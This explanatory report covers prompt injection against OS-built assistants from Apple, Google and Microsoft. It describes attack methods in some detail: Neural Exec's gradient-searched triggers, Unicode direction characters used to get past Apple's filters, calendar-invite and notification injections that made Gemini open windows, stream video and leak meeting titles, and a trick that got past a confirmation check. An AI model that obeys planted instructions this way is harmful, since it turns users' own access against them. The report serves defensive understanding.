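# Prompt injection against AI assistants built into operating systems, and the risks of customising them for enterprises

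## What are these assistants, and what is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, an AI system that responds to text with more text. The attacker inserts instructions into the text the model receives, and the model follows them instead of those from its user or developer. When such models only answered questions, a successful attack usually produced nothing worse than a bad answer. Apple, Google and Microsoft have since added language models to the assistants on iPhones, Android phones and Windows PCs, where software built on the model can read a person's mail, open apps, send messages and delete files. Anyone who can send that person an email or a calendar invitation may be able to add text to the input of a model with this access.

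### Three assistants

Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, in June 2026 and shipped it in September with iOS 27, the current iPhone system. According to Apple (2026), it can find things in a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen, look up current information on the web, and act across apps, for example by drafting an email or editing and sharing photos. It can also search content from other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, the system's search function. Siri and Spotlight now share one interface, so pulling down on the screen to look for an app also invokes Siri, as Klosowski (2026) pointed out in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The assistant is still a beta. In late September users had to join a waitlist and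 needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data*. Apple said in June that iPhones in the European Union would not get Siri AI at first, and that its release in China would have to wait for regulators.

Apple built the five models behind these features in collaboration with Google. Two run on the device. One has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other has 20 billion, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The other three models run in Private Cloud Compute, a server system Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, can keep or read a user's data. Apple assigns "agentic tool use and complex reasoning" to the largest server model, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. A request that takes several steps across several apps may therefore leave the phone, although the search index and the catalogue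 of app actions stay on it.

Developers of other apps can use this machinery in two ways. With the Foundation Models framework, an app sends its own instructions and text to a model, such as the small one on the device, and gets an answer back through an interface that the operating system controls. *Rotten Apples*, a paper from RSAC, which runs a large security conference, reports that every call to the on-device model appears to pass through one filter that checks the input for unsafe content and another that checks the output. With App Intents, the app offers its actions to Siri, and Siri's model chooses which action to call and fills in the details, according to Apple's June 2026 developer talk *Secure your app*. Planted text that reaches an app's own agent can make the agent misuse whatever the developer has connected to it, while planted text that reaches Siri from any source may trigger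 an action in an app that had nothing to do with the text.

On Android, Google is replacing its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, with Gemini, which runs on Google's language models. Google emailed users in August 2026 to say that the change on phones would begin on September 4. By the end of the month, Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, could no longer find the option to switch back on phones from Samsung, Poco and Vivo. Playtech's *Google Assistant dispare de pe telefoanele Android*, a Romanian article, reports that the old Assistant remains for now on Google's home speakers and displays, and that during 2026 Gemini moved from answering questions to carrying out actions and connecting to outside services. Google's counterpart to App Intents is AppFunctions. NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026) treats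 the two as evidence of an industry-wide shift. NowSecure is a security vendor with an interest in that conclusion, but two of the three big system makers have adopted much the same arrangement.

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, two of which are relevant to people who work on Windows. The first, consumer Copilot, ships with the operating system. In October 2025 Microsoft announced an experimental addition to it, Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through apps and files as a person would to update documents, organise folders, book tickets or send emails. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes it as a preview for volunteer testers that is off by default, has its own Windows account and initially has access to a few folders such as Documents and Downloads. The second, Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the assistant for the company's work suite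 of mail, documents and meetings. It is not part of Windows, but employees use it from the same desktop and enterprises extend it with their own data, instructions and tools, so a study of customised assistants should include it.

### One sequence of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The software around the model assembles that sequence from several sources. Apple's engineers list three: the developer's instructions about the model's purpose and role (commonly called the system prompt), the user's request, and extra information such as calendar events or stored recipes. If the model calls a tool, meaning a function such as "send message" or "fetch feed", the software appends the result to the sequence and runs the model again. The full sequence the model receives each time it runs is its context.

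System prompts are written in ordinary prose. In August 2024 the programmer Simon Willison, who has long written about prompt injection, published some that a Reddit user had found in a test version of Apple's macOS. In one of them, Apple instructed the model to help a user respond to mail, keep the reply within 50 words and not make up facts. Special markers showed where the system's part of the text began and ended. Models are trained to give weight to such markers, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and no mechanism forces the model to rank the text inside them above the text that comes later. Willison thought that Apple's prompts looked "pretty susceptible" to injection.

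Suppose, as a harmless example, that a colleague sends an email saying Thursday's meeting has moved to another room. Near the bottom, the email also asks any AI system that processes it to mention that the sender is the best-dressed person in the office. When the recipient taps a button for a summary, the software combines a system prompt (summarise the message below in two sentences), the user's request and the full text of the email, and sends them to the model. The model produces its summary one token at a time, and everything in the context can influence each token. Because developers train these models to comply with requests, the model may follow the one in the email and include the compliment in its summary.

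Quite often the model will summarise the email properly and either ignore the injected instruction or report that it is there. Sometimes it will comply, and the recipient will read that the meeting has moved and that the sender dresses superbly. The compliment appears as the assistant's own words, with nothing to show that the sender asked for it. No program has crashed and no malware has run. The outcome depends on the model, the wording and the rest of the context, which is why Apple's engineers call the model a "probabilistic engine" that attackers can trick.

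Database programmers faced a similar problem decades ago. When a web form pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, visitors could write commands of their own. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. Language models have no such separate channel. Any message, file or web page that an assistant retrieves is mixed in with the user's request, and the model may treat it as a command, as Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains. Apple recommends that developers wrap outside text in tags that mark it as untrusted, but the tags are only more tokens, and Apple's engineers warn that an attacker can write text that cancels them.

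It would also be hard to decide where an enforced boundary should run. A user who tells an assistant to "do what Anna asks in her email" wants it to follow instructions in the email. A rule that made the assistant ignore all instructions in retrieved text would block that request, but an exception for Anna's emails would let anyone who could write in her name instruct the assistant. Apple tells developers that defence against indirect prompt injection is still a research problem, and advises them to work out how exposed their app is and reduce that exposure.

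### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text into the assistant to try to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make a company's support bot recite its confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or document, and the victim is the person whose assistant processes it. Kai Greshake and colleagues named the indirect form in a 2023 paper that demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Microsoft now calls it cross-prompt injection, or XPIA, and includes malicious content in on-screen buttons and windows as well as in documents. The company lists data theft and malware installation as possible results.

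Apple's engineers divide the effects of an indirect injection into two kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the details of an action the user wanted, such as redirecting a message meant for the user's mother to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action takes place. Their example of action poisoning begins with an email summary much like the one above, but the planted text leads the model to open a web page at an address the attacker has chosen, with the content of the email attached to the address, which sends that content to the attacker.

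A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce content that its safety rules forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. Often the person who wants the content supplies the input. Apple's engineers excluded jailbreaks from their talk, which dealt with an outside attacker trying to compromise an app. They had good reason to separate the two problems, because a defence against jailbreaks may do nothing against injection. For example, a filter for unsafe content would not catch a planted request to forward the latest invoice to a new address, because the request contains no profanity or dangerous knowledge. A single attack can still involve both, such as the one against Apple's on-device model that RSAC reported in October 2025. Apple hardened its systems against that attack in iOS 26.4.

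In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) rank these attacks on one scale by the access an attacker needs, the power of the system under attack and the reach of the harm. The scale begins with direct injection, which they date to 2022, followed by jailbreaks and indirect injection, then the exploitation of agents (systems that choose and carry out steps with tools), and finally attacks on several agents at once, from 2025 on. They say that the levels overlap. Their explanation of the cause is more useful. They argue that companies connected models to outside data and tools, and that defences designed for systems that only answered questions do not transfer cleanly to connected ones. The compliment in the email summary and the stolen email exploit the same weakness in the model, but the theft also depends on the software being able to open a web page.

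### Three conditions for data theft

Willison says that weakness becomes dangerous when an assistant has access to private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker needs all three to steal data. Without private data there is nothing worth taking, without untrusted content the attacker's instructions never reach the assistant, and without outside communication the assistant can't send the data to the attacker. The idea has spread widely enough that Apple teaches it to developers.

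Willison applied an early version of the idea to Siri. When Apple postponed in March 2025 the personalised assistant it had advertised the year before, he had a hunch that security was the reason, because the new Siri would combine private data, callable tools and messages from strangers. The explanation that leaked from inside Apple, however, was that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. The assistant Apple released in September 2026 has the combination that worried him. Scientific American came to the same view of the design in June, but noted that no independent researcher had yet tested the new Siri in real-world use.

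The first two conditions tend to occur together in a system assistant. An inbox is private, but anybody who knows the address can write to it, and a calendar that accepts invitations is similar. Copilot Actions met all three conditions even in its preview design, because a Downloads folder can hold files from strangers next to the user's own and the agent could send email. Whether Gemini meets them depends more on which apps and services a user has connected.

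A way to send data out is the condition that is easiest to overlook. Email is an obvious channel, but requesting a web address also transmits whatever the address contains, and software makes such requests constantly. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security found in 2025, the data left in the web address of an image that the software loaded without anyone clicking.

Some uses of the same technology do not meet all three conditions of the trifecta. If an app calls Apple's on-device model only to correct spelling and gives it no tools, planted text can spoil the result or mislead the reader, who may then do real damage, but the model cannot send the document anywhere. Private processing removes none of the three conditions. Running a model on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute keeps data away from Apple and eavesdroppers, but it does not stop an injected assistant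 from misusing access that the user has granted.

The conditions also cover only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete photos or spend a victim's money doesn't need a way to send data out, so Apple widens the last condition to include any action with a side effect. This includes even setting a kitchen timer, because the model writes the timer's label and an injection can store an instruction there. When the user later asks for a list of timers, the label goes back into the context and the model processes the attacker's text again.

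## How was Apple's on-device model made to obey text planted by an attacker?

RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model worked even if the model could not take actions. It needed only an app that passes outside text to the model and displays the answer, as any app that summarises web pages does. The researchers planted text that made the model abandon the app's task and write an insult of their choosing, which Apple's safety filters failed to block. They used Neural Exec, a technique one of them had helped to invent, to make the model obey the planted instruction, and special characters to disguise the forbidden words from the filters.

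### One call, two filters

The system call that runs Apple's on-device model also runs an input filter and an output filter. Apple had published few details about the filters, so RSAC partly inferred how they work. If the input filter finds unsafe content, the request fails before the model runs. If the output filter finds unsafe content, the app gets no answer. RSAC knew of no way to reach the model without passing through both filters.

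The security company CyCraft tested the model in June 2025. Its study, *A First Look*, reports that Apple's developer documentation describes a similar arrangement. Apple trained the model to be cautious with sensitive topics and added "guardrails" that scan inputs and outputs for material such as violence, self-harm and adult sexual content. The system returned an error when CyCraft asked how to make a bomb, but the model answered when asked how to make tea. Both the training and the guardrails deal with the subject of the text. Neither RSAC nor CyCraft describes a component that checks whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page.

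In RSAC's threat model (its assumptions about what the attacker can do and wants), an iPhone app uses Apple's on-device model to automate work on emails, web pages and PDF documents. The attacker controls part of a page or email that the app will process, and wants the app to produce harmful output that the filters would normally block. The planted text therefore has to override the app's instructions, and both the text and the resulting answer have to pass the filters.

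### How Neural Exec finds its triggers

Dario Pasquini, then a researcher at RSAC, had already worked on the first problem. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) divides an injection into the payload, which states what the attacker wants done, and an "execution trigger", which gets the model to treat the payload as an instruction instead of as material to summarise or translate. The best-known trigger is a sentence telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. People had always written triggers by hand, but Pasquini and colleagues turned the job into a search that a computer could carry out.

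They began by defining a perfect trigger. Let M(x) be the model's answer to the text x, a the payload, T(a) the payload with the trigger attached, and P(...) the complete prompt an app builds around outside text. The trigger works perfectly if, for every payload and every prompt,

M(P(T(a))) ≡ M(a)

where ≡ means that the two answers do the same job, even if the wording differs. In other words, the model should respond as though the payload were the only thing it had received. The name comes from exec, an operating-system call that replaces the running program with another.

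This definition is of little use to a search program because it doesn't distinguish a trigger that nearly works from a useless one. The researchers therefore scored triggers by probability. They gave the model the payload by itself and recorded the answer. Then they put the payload and a candidate trigger inside a larger prompt and calculated how likely the model was to give the same answer. If the payload asks for a poem and the surrounding prompt asks for a translation, the score rises as the model becomes more likely to write the poem. The program averages the score over many payloads and prompts.

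The scoring gives the most weight to the start of the answer. In an answer of n tokens, the score for token j has a weight of (n − j)². During scoring, the program supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, but in a real attack the model has to produce them itself, and an early mistake can make the rest of the answer wrong. The researchers found that this weighting produced better triggers.

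There are too many possible 20-token triggers to try them all, but with access to the model's weights, the program can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement at each position would improve the score. It tries a random selection of the promising replacements, scores the resulting triggers, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. Andy Zou and colleagues had developed this kind of search for jailbreaks. For Neural Exec, it usually took 150 to 250 rounds.

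The paper's main triggers consist of a 15-token prefix and a 5-token suffix, with the payload in between. They look like gibberish, mixing unrelated words, stray brackets and fragments of code. The search for them drew on about 50,000 different instructions as payloads and about a million possible prompts, so an attacker can use a new instruction as the payload without repeating the search.

The trigger also has to survive whatever an app does to a document before the model receives it. Many apps split long documents into chunks and pass on only those most relevant to the user's question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Splitting can separate the trigger from its payload, and the selection step can discard both. While searching for triggers, Pasquini and colleagues placed the trigger and payload at random points inside ordinary paragraphs, so that the program favoured triggers that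 worked there. They also excluded line breaks, where software tends to split text. In a simulation with chunks of 500 characters, the whole attack text reached the model about 80 percent of the time.

The researchers also tried the attack on a live service, HuggingChat, a public chatbot that can search the web. Pasquini hid a harmless payload on his own web page that told the chatbot to convince the user that Pasquini did not exist and to suggest looking for Spiderman instead. The attack worked when the researchers asked HuggingChat who Pasquini was.

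In the main experiment, the researchers made a trigger for each of four open models and tested it on 100 new combinations of prompt and payload. The triggers succeeded 91 percent of the time on average, at least twice the rate of the best of 12 handwritten triggers. Another language model judged the results, counting an answer as a success even if the target model had also completed its original task. A blocklist of known triggers would offer little protection, since two triggers from searches that differed only in their random starting point shared just 5 percent of their tokens.

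In its account, RSAC gives a trigger that works on Apple's model but doesn't explain how the team made it. The search for a trigger requires the model's weights, which RSAC believes Apple keeps out of reach of users and apps. Triggers sometimes carry over from one model to another, as the HuggingChat one did to the service's other chat models, so RSAC may have developed its trigger on an open model, though this is a guess. The news site AppleInsider wrote that attackers don't need access to the weights. That is true if they already have a working trigger, but it is unclear whether they could make one without the weights.

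### Hiding the words from the filters

The trigger alone might have made the model obey, but a filter would have caught the offensive words in the payload or the answer. RSAC avoided this by using Unicode characters that control text direction, which exist so that Arabic or Hebrew can appear correctly inside an English sentence. These characters made the text the filters inspected differ from the text on the user's screen, so the filters detected nothing unsafe and the user still saw the insult. The same technique often bypassed the model's safety training too.

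Attackers have used such characters against security filters for years, and RSAC reported being surprised that they "just worked" against Apple's. The method depends on the app displaying the text normally, which a developer could prevent.

An attacker who wanted to steal data might not need to disguise the planted text, because a request to forward an invoice contains nothing for such filters to catch. Getting past the filters was harder for RSAC than it would be for many thieves, but the rest of its task was easier because its payload only had to produce text.

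### What RSAC measured and what it inferred

RSAC tested the attack with three pools of text: system prompts for ordinary tasks (such as changing a passage to American spelling), harmful strings the researchers had written, and paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles. For each trial, they picked one item from each pool at random, combined the harmful string with the trigger and the disguise, hid the result in the Wikipedia text, and sent everything to Apple's model through the operating system. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials.

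Allowing only for chance, the 100 trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 67 to 83 percent for prompts of this kind. RSAC published a single figure for the whole attack, so readers cannot tell how many failures happened because the model ignored the trigger and how many because a filter caught the text. RSAC also gave no figure for a handwritten trigger under the same conditions, so the test does not show how much Neural Exec contributed.

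The 76 percent refers to text the model was forced to produce, but RSAC also makes broader claims about personal data. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, RSAC's summary for general readers, suggests that an attacker might have reached health data in the SmartGym fitness app or family videos edited in VLLO. RSAC reasoned that an attacker who controls the model's output can misuse whatever the app has connected to the model. The reasoning is sound, but RSAC did not report taking data from either app. According to its technical account, the damage depends on the data and functions the developer has made available to the model, and on the app's other defences.

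Petros Efstathopoulos, RSAC's vice president of research, said his team had "verified" that the attack could add a new contact to a user's contact list. An attacker could then give their own number a trusted name, such as "mom". The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* (2026) quotes him without explaining how the team did it or how often it worked, and neither of RSAC's own accounts mentions it. If he is right, the attack could do more than produce text, but outsiders have no published details to check. Adding a contact is still less serious than the case Willison raised when Apple first described a Siri that could act across apps, in which a text message gets Siri to forward a password-reset email to the attacker.

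### How many people were exposed?

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were already using apps that the attack could have affected. The researchers took the apps that Apple had showcased by September 2025 as using the on-device model and looked up how many App Store reviews each had. They estimated the number of downloads from the review counts by assuming that between 0.5 and 5 percent of customers write a review. They then estimated how many of those downloads were recent enough to include the version with Apple's model.

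The range is wide almost entirely because of the assumption about how many customers write reviews. If 5,000 reviews came from people with the right version, there would be 100,000 customers if 5 percent write reviews, and 1 million if 0.5 percent do. The true number could be above the range because RSAC counted only apps that Apple had chosen to promote. It could be below the range because one person may use several of the apps, and because the method includes no check on whether each app gives the model text from strangers. A fitness app that processes only its owner's workouts, for example, would be hard to attack in this way.

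Press reports made the figures less clear. The Register changed the upper estimate to a million apps. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* said the attack could manipulate private data in other companies' apps, then gave the 76 percent success rate, which RSAC had measured only for text. Both also repeated RSAC's figure of 200 million, which counts all devices able to run Apple Intelligence, whether or not they had a vulnerable app.

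### Apple's fix

RSAC told Apple about the attack on October 15, 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on March 24, 2026. Apple also reviewed RSAC's technical account before publication. Efstathopoulos said the update stops the attack his team developed. Apple has not publicly explained what it changed and did not answer The Register's questions, so the evidence for the fix is RSAC's statement.

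The missing explanation matters because Apple could have stopped this attack in at least two ways. It could have made the filters handle text-direction characters, which would block the disguised insult but leave the model just as likely to follow a trigger. Or it could have made the model or the filters resist triggers, which would also help against payloads that contain nothing offensive. A success rate for the updated system might show which approach Apple took, but RSAC published none. Efstathopoulos called prompt injection in general "a cat and mouse problem".

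RSAC had seen no sign that anyone used the attack outside its own tests. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful injection may not leave an obvious trace, and RSAC did not describe how it checked.

### An earlier and milder result

CyCraft tested the same model four months before RSAC's disclosure and was fairly impressed. On June 21, 2025, it tried 196 prompt injections on the first test version of macOS 26. The system blocked 70.4 percent of them, and about 58 worked. For comparison, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-nano each blocked 69.5 percent, and Llama-3.2-3B blocked 55.1 percent. When CyCraft put the key words of its safety rules in capital letters, as Apple advises developers to do, the system blocked about 11 more prompts, which raised its share to 76.0 percent. RSAC's 76 percent is an unrelated figure that counts successful attacks.

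CyCraft typed its attacks as the user, making them direct injections against rules in the system prompt, while RSAC hid its attacks in outside text. CyCraft took its prompts from existing research collections and used another language model to judge which had worked. RSAC used a trigger found by a purpose-built search and a disguise designed to get past Apple's filters. The comparison suggests that stock prompts can make a system look safer than it is against a prepared attacker. It doesn't show that Apple's defences got worse between June and October. CyCraft sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to encourage testing, though its verdict on Apple was favourable.

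In CyCraft's tests, Apple's system resisted jailbreaks much better than injections. It scored 99.5 percent on 2,280 jailbreak prompts, where 100 would mean complete resistance, and the guardrails stopped most attempts before the model answered. The guardrails screen for forbidden content, which is what jailbreaks request. Filters that check content but not where an instruction came from would be expected to do worse against injections. Resistance to jailbreaks weakened when CyCraft had a second model rewrite 50 of the prompts in response to the Apple model's answers. Most attempts still failed, but 13 of the rewritten prompts drew technical details that an attacker might find useful.

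### Does running the model on the phone help?

Processing an email on the phone keeps it away from eavesdroppers and server operators, but an instruction planted in the email still reaches the model. RSAC used the on-device model throughout its test.

Because every app reaches the model through the operating system, Apple can apply the same filters to all of them and fix them all with one update. But a method that bypasses the filters works against every app that relies on them, and people who put off the update stay exposed. An attacker can also practise on their own Mac, where no server operator would notice hundreds of failed attempts.

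A phone has room only for a fairly small model, and heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* and The Register both report that smaller models are generally considered easier to attack. Neither cites a direct comparison, and the results described above are mixed. GPT-4.1-nano, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, did no better than Apple's model in CyCraft's test. Pasquini and colleagues also successfully attacked a model with 47 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as Apple's, although they had access to the larger model's weights.

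Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists susceptibility to prompt injection, along with hallucination, as a risk the company works to reduce. The safety datasets it describes cover summaries, answers and brainstorming on sensitive subjects, which is closer to testing for jailbreaks than for injection.

Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) have since independently studied other Apple models in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*. They looked at small models that Apple ships for single tasks, including the filters that sort text messages on iPhones. Invisible characters changed the Indian-English filter's label in 13 of 20 cases. Even without tampering, the message filters labelled 8 or 9 out of 10 handmade phishing messages as "transactional". These filters share a weakness with the ones RSAC beat, because a change invisible on the screen can alter the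 result, but they are not language models, and changing a label is not prompt injection. The message filters in the study came from iOS 26.1 and earlier, before Apple's fix. Agyemang and colleagues also found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 model files they collected, but that does not show that the weights of Apple's language model are equally easy to obtain.

No comparable test of Siri AI or the language models Apple introduced in 2026 appears to have been published by early October. The 2025 success rates are for older software. They also cover only what a model could be made to write, while Siri AI can send messages and change data.

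## How can a calendar invitation or email take control of a phone assistant?

Almost eight months before RSAC reported its attack to Apple, Nassi, Cohen and Yair told Google that a meeting invitation could make its Gemini assistant open the windows of a flat, delete appointments and stream video of the user. In the attacks described in their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the attacker only had to know the victim's email address and send an invitation or email with a suitable title or subject line. The attacker did not need access to the model's weights, special hardware or a computer search for a trigger. The researchers tested Gemini's website, its mobile app and a version of Google Assistant that ran on Gemini's models.

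### How Gemini divided its work

At the time, these assistants had two levels of agents. The top level was an orchestrator, a general language model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, which split the user's request into tasks and started a specialist agent for each one. The Calendar agent could list, create, change and delete events. The Google Home agent could operate lights, locks, heating and other connected devices, and the Utilities agent could open apps and web addresses on Android phones. Other agents handled Gmail, Drive, Maps and YouTube.

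Google had built two restrictions into this design. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Home agent. Each agent also worked in a context that the other agents could not read, and passed only its output to the orchestrator. An instruction planted in a calendar event should therefore have reached an agent whose tools could affect only the calendar.

### From an invitation to an open window

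The attack on the windows went as follows:

1. The attacker sends a meeting invitation with the planted text as its title, and Google Calendar adds the event to the victim's calendar.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. The orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which fetches them.
3. The Calendar agent returns the list to the orchestrator, titles included, so the planted text enters the orchestrator's context.
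4. Gemini answers the question. The windows stay shut for now, because the planted text tells the model to wait for an ordinary reply such as "thanks".
5. The user thanks Gemini. The orchestrator runs again with the whole conversation in its context, follows the planted instruction and starts the Home agent, which opens the windows.

The planted titles were in plain English and had the same structure. Each began with fake markers for the end of a block of calendar data, so that the rest would appear to come from outside the event. The rest contained a claim that the user had given Gemini a new role, a description of the action to take and a list of the replies that should trigger it. The researchers mostly had to change only the action to get a different result.

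The delay was necessary because Google's protections stopped an injection from immediately activating an unrelated agent, according to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later study from SafeBreach, the security company where Or Yair works. The researchers got round this with delayed tool invocation, a technique that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already published. It splits the attack across two turns of the conversation. In the first turn, the planted text only has to get into the orchestrator's context, which happens whenever the Calendar agent lists events, because the list includes their titles. In the second turn, the orchestrator starts the Home agent itself, as the rules allow.

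Both restrictions remained in force. The Calendar agent never started another agent, and no agent read another's private context. But the rule about starting agents limited only which component could start them, not whose instructions could prompt it to do so. The private contexts separated the specialists from one another, but all their output still went to the one component that could start any of them.

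### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues sort their attacks into five classes. The first, short-term context poisoning, affects a single conversation and is the starting point for the rest. In one demonstration, the user thanked Gemini for listing some events, and Gemini replied by recommending an investment in a Kickstarter project the attacker had chosen, with a link. In another, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse. RSAC's insult had much the same effect, but in these demonstrations the user had asked the assistant about meetings.

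Long-term memory poisoning plants an instruction in "Saved Info", where Gemini keeps facts and preferences between conversations, so the attacker doesn't need to inject it again each time. Rehberger had already done this to the web version of Gemini, and the 2025 study includes the attack for completeness but doesn't demonstrate it again. SafeBreach later reported that the team's delayed triggers had failed to make Gemini save anything to memory or schedule a recurring action. Yair suspected that Google checked those features more strictly.

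In tool misuse, the agent that retrieves the planted text also carries out the attack. The researchers asked Gemini's web version to read out the week's events, and the Calendar agent then deleted one of the user's other events at random. They also made it add events. These attacks are limited to what one agent can do, but that can be a lot, since an assistant that manages a calendar needs permission to change it.

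In automatic agent invocation, the injected instructions make the assistant call a different agent, as in the attack on the windows. The same method switched on a boiler and controlled the lights. OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* describes a demonstration in a Tel Aviv flat in which the lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up and the boiler came on. An open window or shutter could help a burglar, and a boiler might run for hours before the owner notices if nobody is at home.

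The last class, automatic app invocation, extends the attack to other apps on the phone. When the user thanked Gemini, the Utilities agent opened a link to a Zoom meeting, which launched the Zoom app and streamed video of the user to the attacker. Gemini did not need camera permission because Zoom already had it. Security specialists call this lateral movement, a term they normally use for an intruder who moves from one computer on a network to another. Opening a web page in the browser revealed the phone's internet address, from which the researchers could estimate its location, and could also start a file download.

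The researchers also used the browser to extract data. One invitation made Gemini build a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings, and a second made it open the address after the user said thanks. The attacker's server received the titles of six meetings. A similar attack by email extracted the subject line of another message in the inbox. Both attacks met Willison's three conditions for data theft.

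App invocation worked only on Android, where the operating system let the assistant launch other apps. The Utilities agent could pass Android a link, and Android would open the browser or Zoom. The researchers could not do the same through Gemini on an iPhone or on the web. The planted text gave the attacker only the powers that Google had given Gemini on that device, so Gemini was most exposed on Android, where it could do more.

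### How strong is the evidence?

Three of the study's 14 attack scenarios are not new demonstrations. Rehberger's earlier work covers the first, disinformation through poisoned memory. The second is phishing, which the researchers argue would work because Gemini had already displayed a link they chose, though they did not try to collect anyone's password. The third is a worm, in which Gemini would send the attacker a victim's email contacts and the attacker's server would mail the same planted text to each of them. The researchers had demonstrated theft of an email's subject line, but not the spread from one victim to the next.

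The route into the assistant is clearer for invitations and emails than for shared documents. The study lists documents as a third route, and its results table links them to short-term poisoning, but in the text those demonstrations use invitations. Nassi, Cohen and Yair say on their website that a simple calendar invitation was enough for every attack in the paper.

The researchers ran all the attacks against Google's live service, which makes the results stronger evidence than tests on a laboratory copy would be. They used only their own accounts and recorded the results on video. Unlike RSAC, they did not report how often each attack succeeded in repeated trials, so the videos show that the attacks were possible but not how reliable they were. The tests also used models and protections from early 2025, which Google has since changed.

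Calendar settings affect who can carry out such an attack. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from senders the user knows, or only after the user responds to the invitation by email. The known-senders setting keeps out most strangers, but a colleague or former partner may count as known, and people like that have reasons to track someone's location or look at their meetings. The researchers assume that most people leave the default in place, but have no figures on how many people use each setting. Google warns that the known-senders setting can reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which the researchers say may put people off using it.

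An event title full of instructions would look odd to anyone who opened the calendar. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports that, according to SafeBreach, a planted event can be hidden under a "Show more" button while Gemini still processes it. The user must also ask Gemini about the calendar and then reply to Gemini. Nassi and colleagues point out that people check their meetings and emails several times a day, but many do so by opening the app, which would not trigger the attack.

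### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop protections. In a June statement to them, Google said the paper "detailed theoretical indirect prompt injection techniques". It said it had since made Gemini ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, improved its handling of suspicious web addresses, and deployed classifiers that look for planted instructions. According to the study, Google's protections were either ineffective or not yet in place when the researchers ran their tests.

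In the demonstrations, Google's public service operated real devices, so "theoretical" describes them poorly. The word is fair if it means that nobody had caught criminals using the techniques. Andy Wen, who works on security products at Google, said that real-world prompt injections were "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Google seems to have taken the findings more seriously than "theoretical" implies. A longer version of its statement credits the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack", and the company sped up work it had already begun.

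Google said it had rerun the original attacks, along with many variations, and confirmed that the new defences worked. Its statement includes no success rates from before or after the changes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) praised the study and argued that developers can block individual injections but not the whole class.

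Nassi and colleagues were more hopeful, estimating that beating their recommended combination of defences would take AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the protections and several months of work. Google's new defences only partly overlapped with these. On August 17, 2025, less than eight weeks after Google's statement, Yair reported that he had found a way past Google's defences by trial and error.

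### Attacks through phone notifications

Yair's new attack, which SafeBreach published in June 2026, began with a phone notification. Gemini on Android can read notifications aloud and reply to them, and the tool it uses to do so passed text from strangers to the model. An attacker could send the planted text through any app that could display a message on the phone, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and SMS, and no longer depended on the victim's calendar settings.

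Even without using any other tools, the attack could make Gemini invent a message from someone the user trusted. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message in which a named colleague asked the user to upload documents to the colleague's Drive folder. The attacker didn't have to know any names, because they could plant an instruction for Gemini to use the first real sender among the other notifications. People are most likely to have notifications read aloud when they can't look at the screen, for instance while driving, so they would have little chance to spot the fake.

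Google's new defences stopped the old delayed trigger. When Yair planted an instruction to open the window after the user said "yes" or "thanks", Gemini refused every time. But if Gemini first asked whether to open the window and the user said yes, the window opened. Yair inferred that a security check compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous output to decide whether the reply made sense as permission. He got past it by making Gemini ask for permission in a way that the check detected but the user did not notice, so a "yes" meant for a harmless question also authorised the attack. Voice assistants make this easier because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question, and the user naturally answers.

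The attack restored nearly everything the 2025 study had achieved, including controlling the windows and opening Zoom. For Zoom, Yair also had to get past a new check that blocked web addresses unless Google's Safe Browsing service classified the site as safe. The test phone contacted a local server that stood in for SafeBreach's real website, so he did not carry out that step over the open internet.

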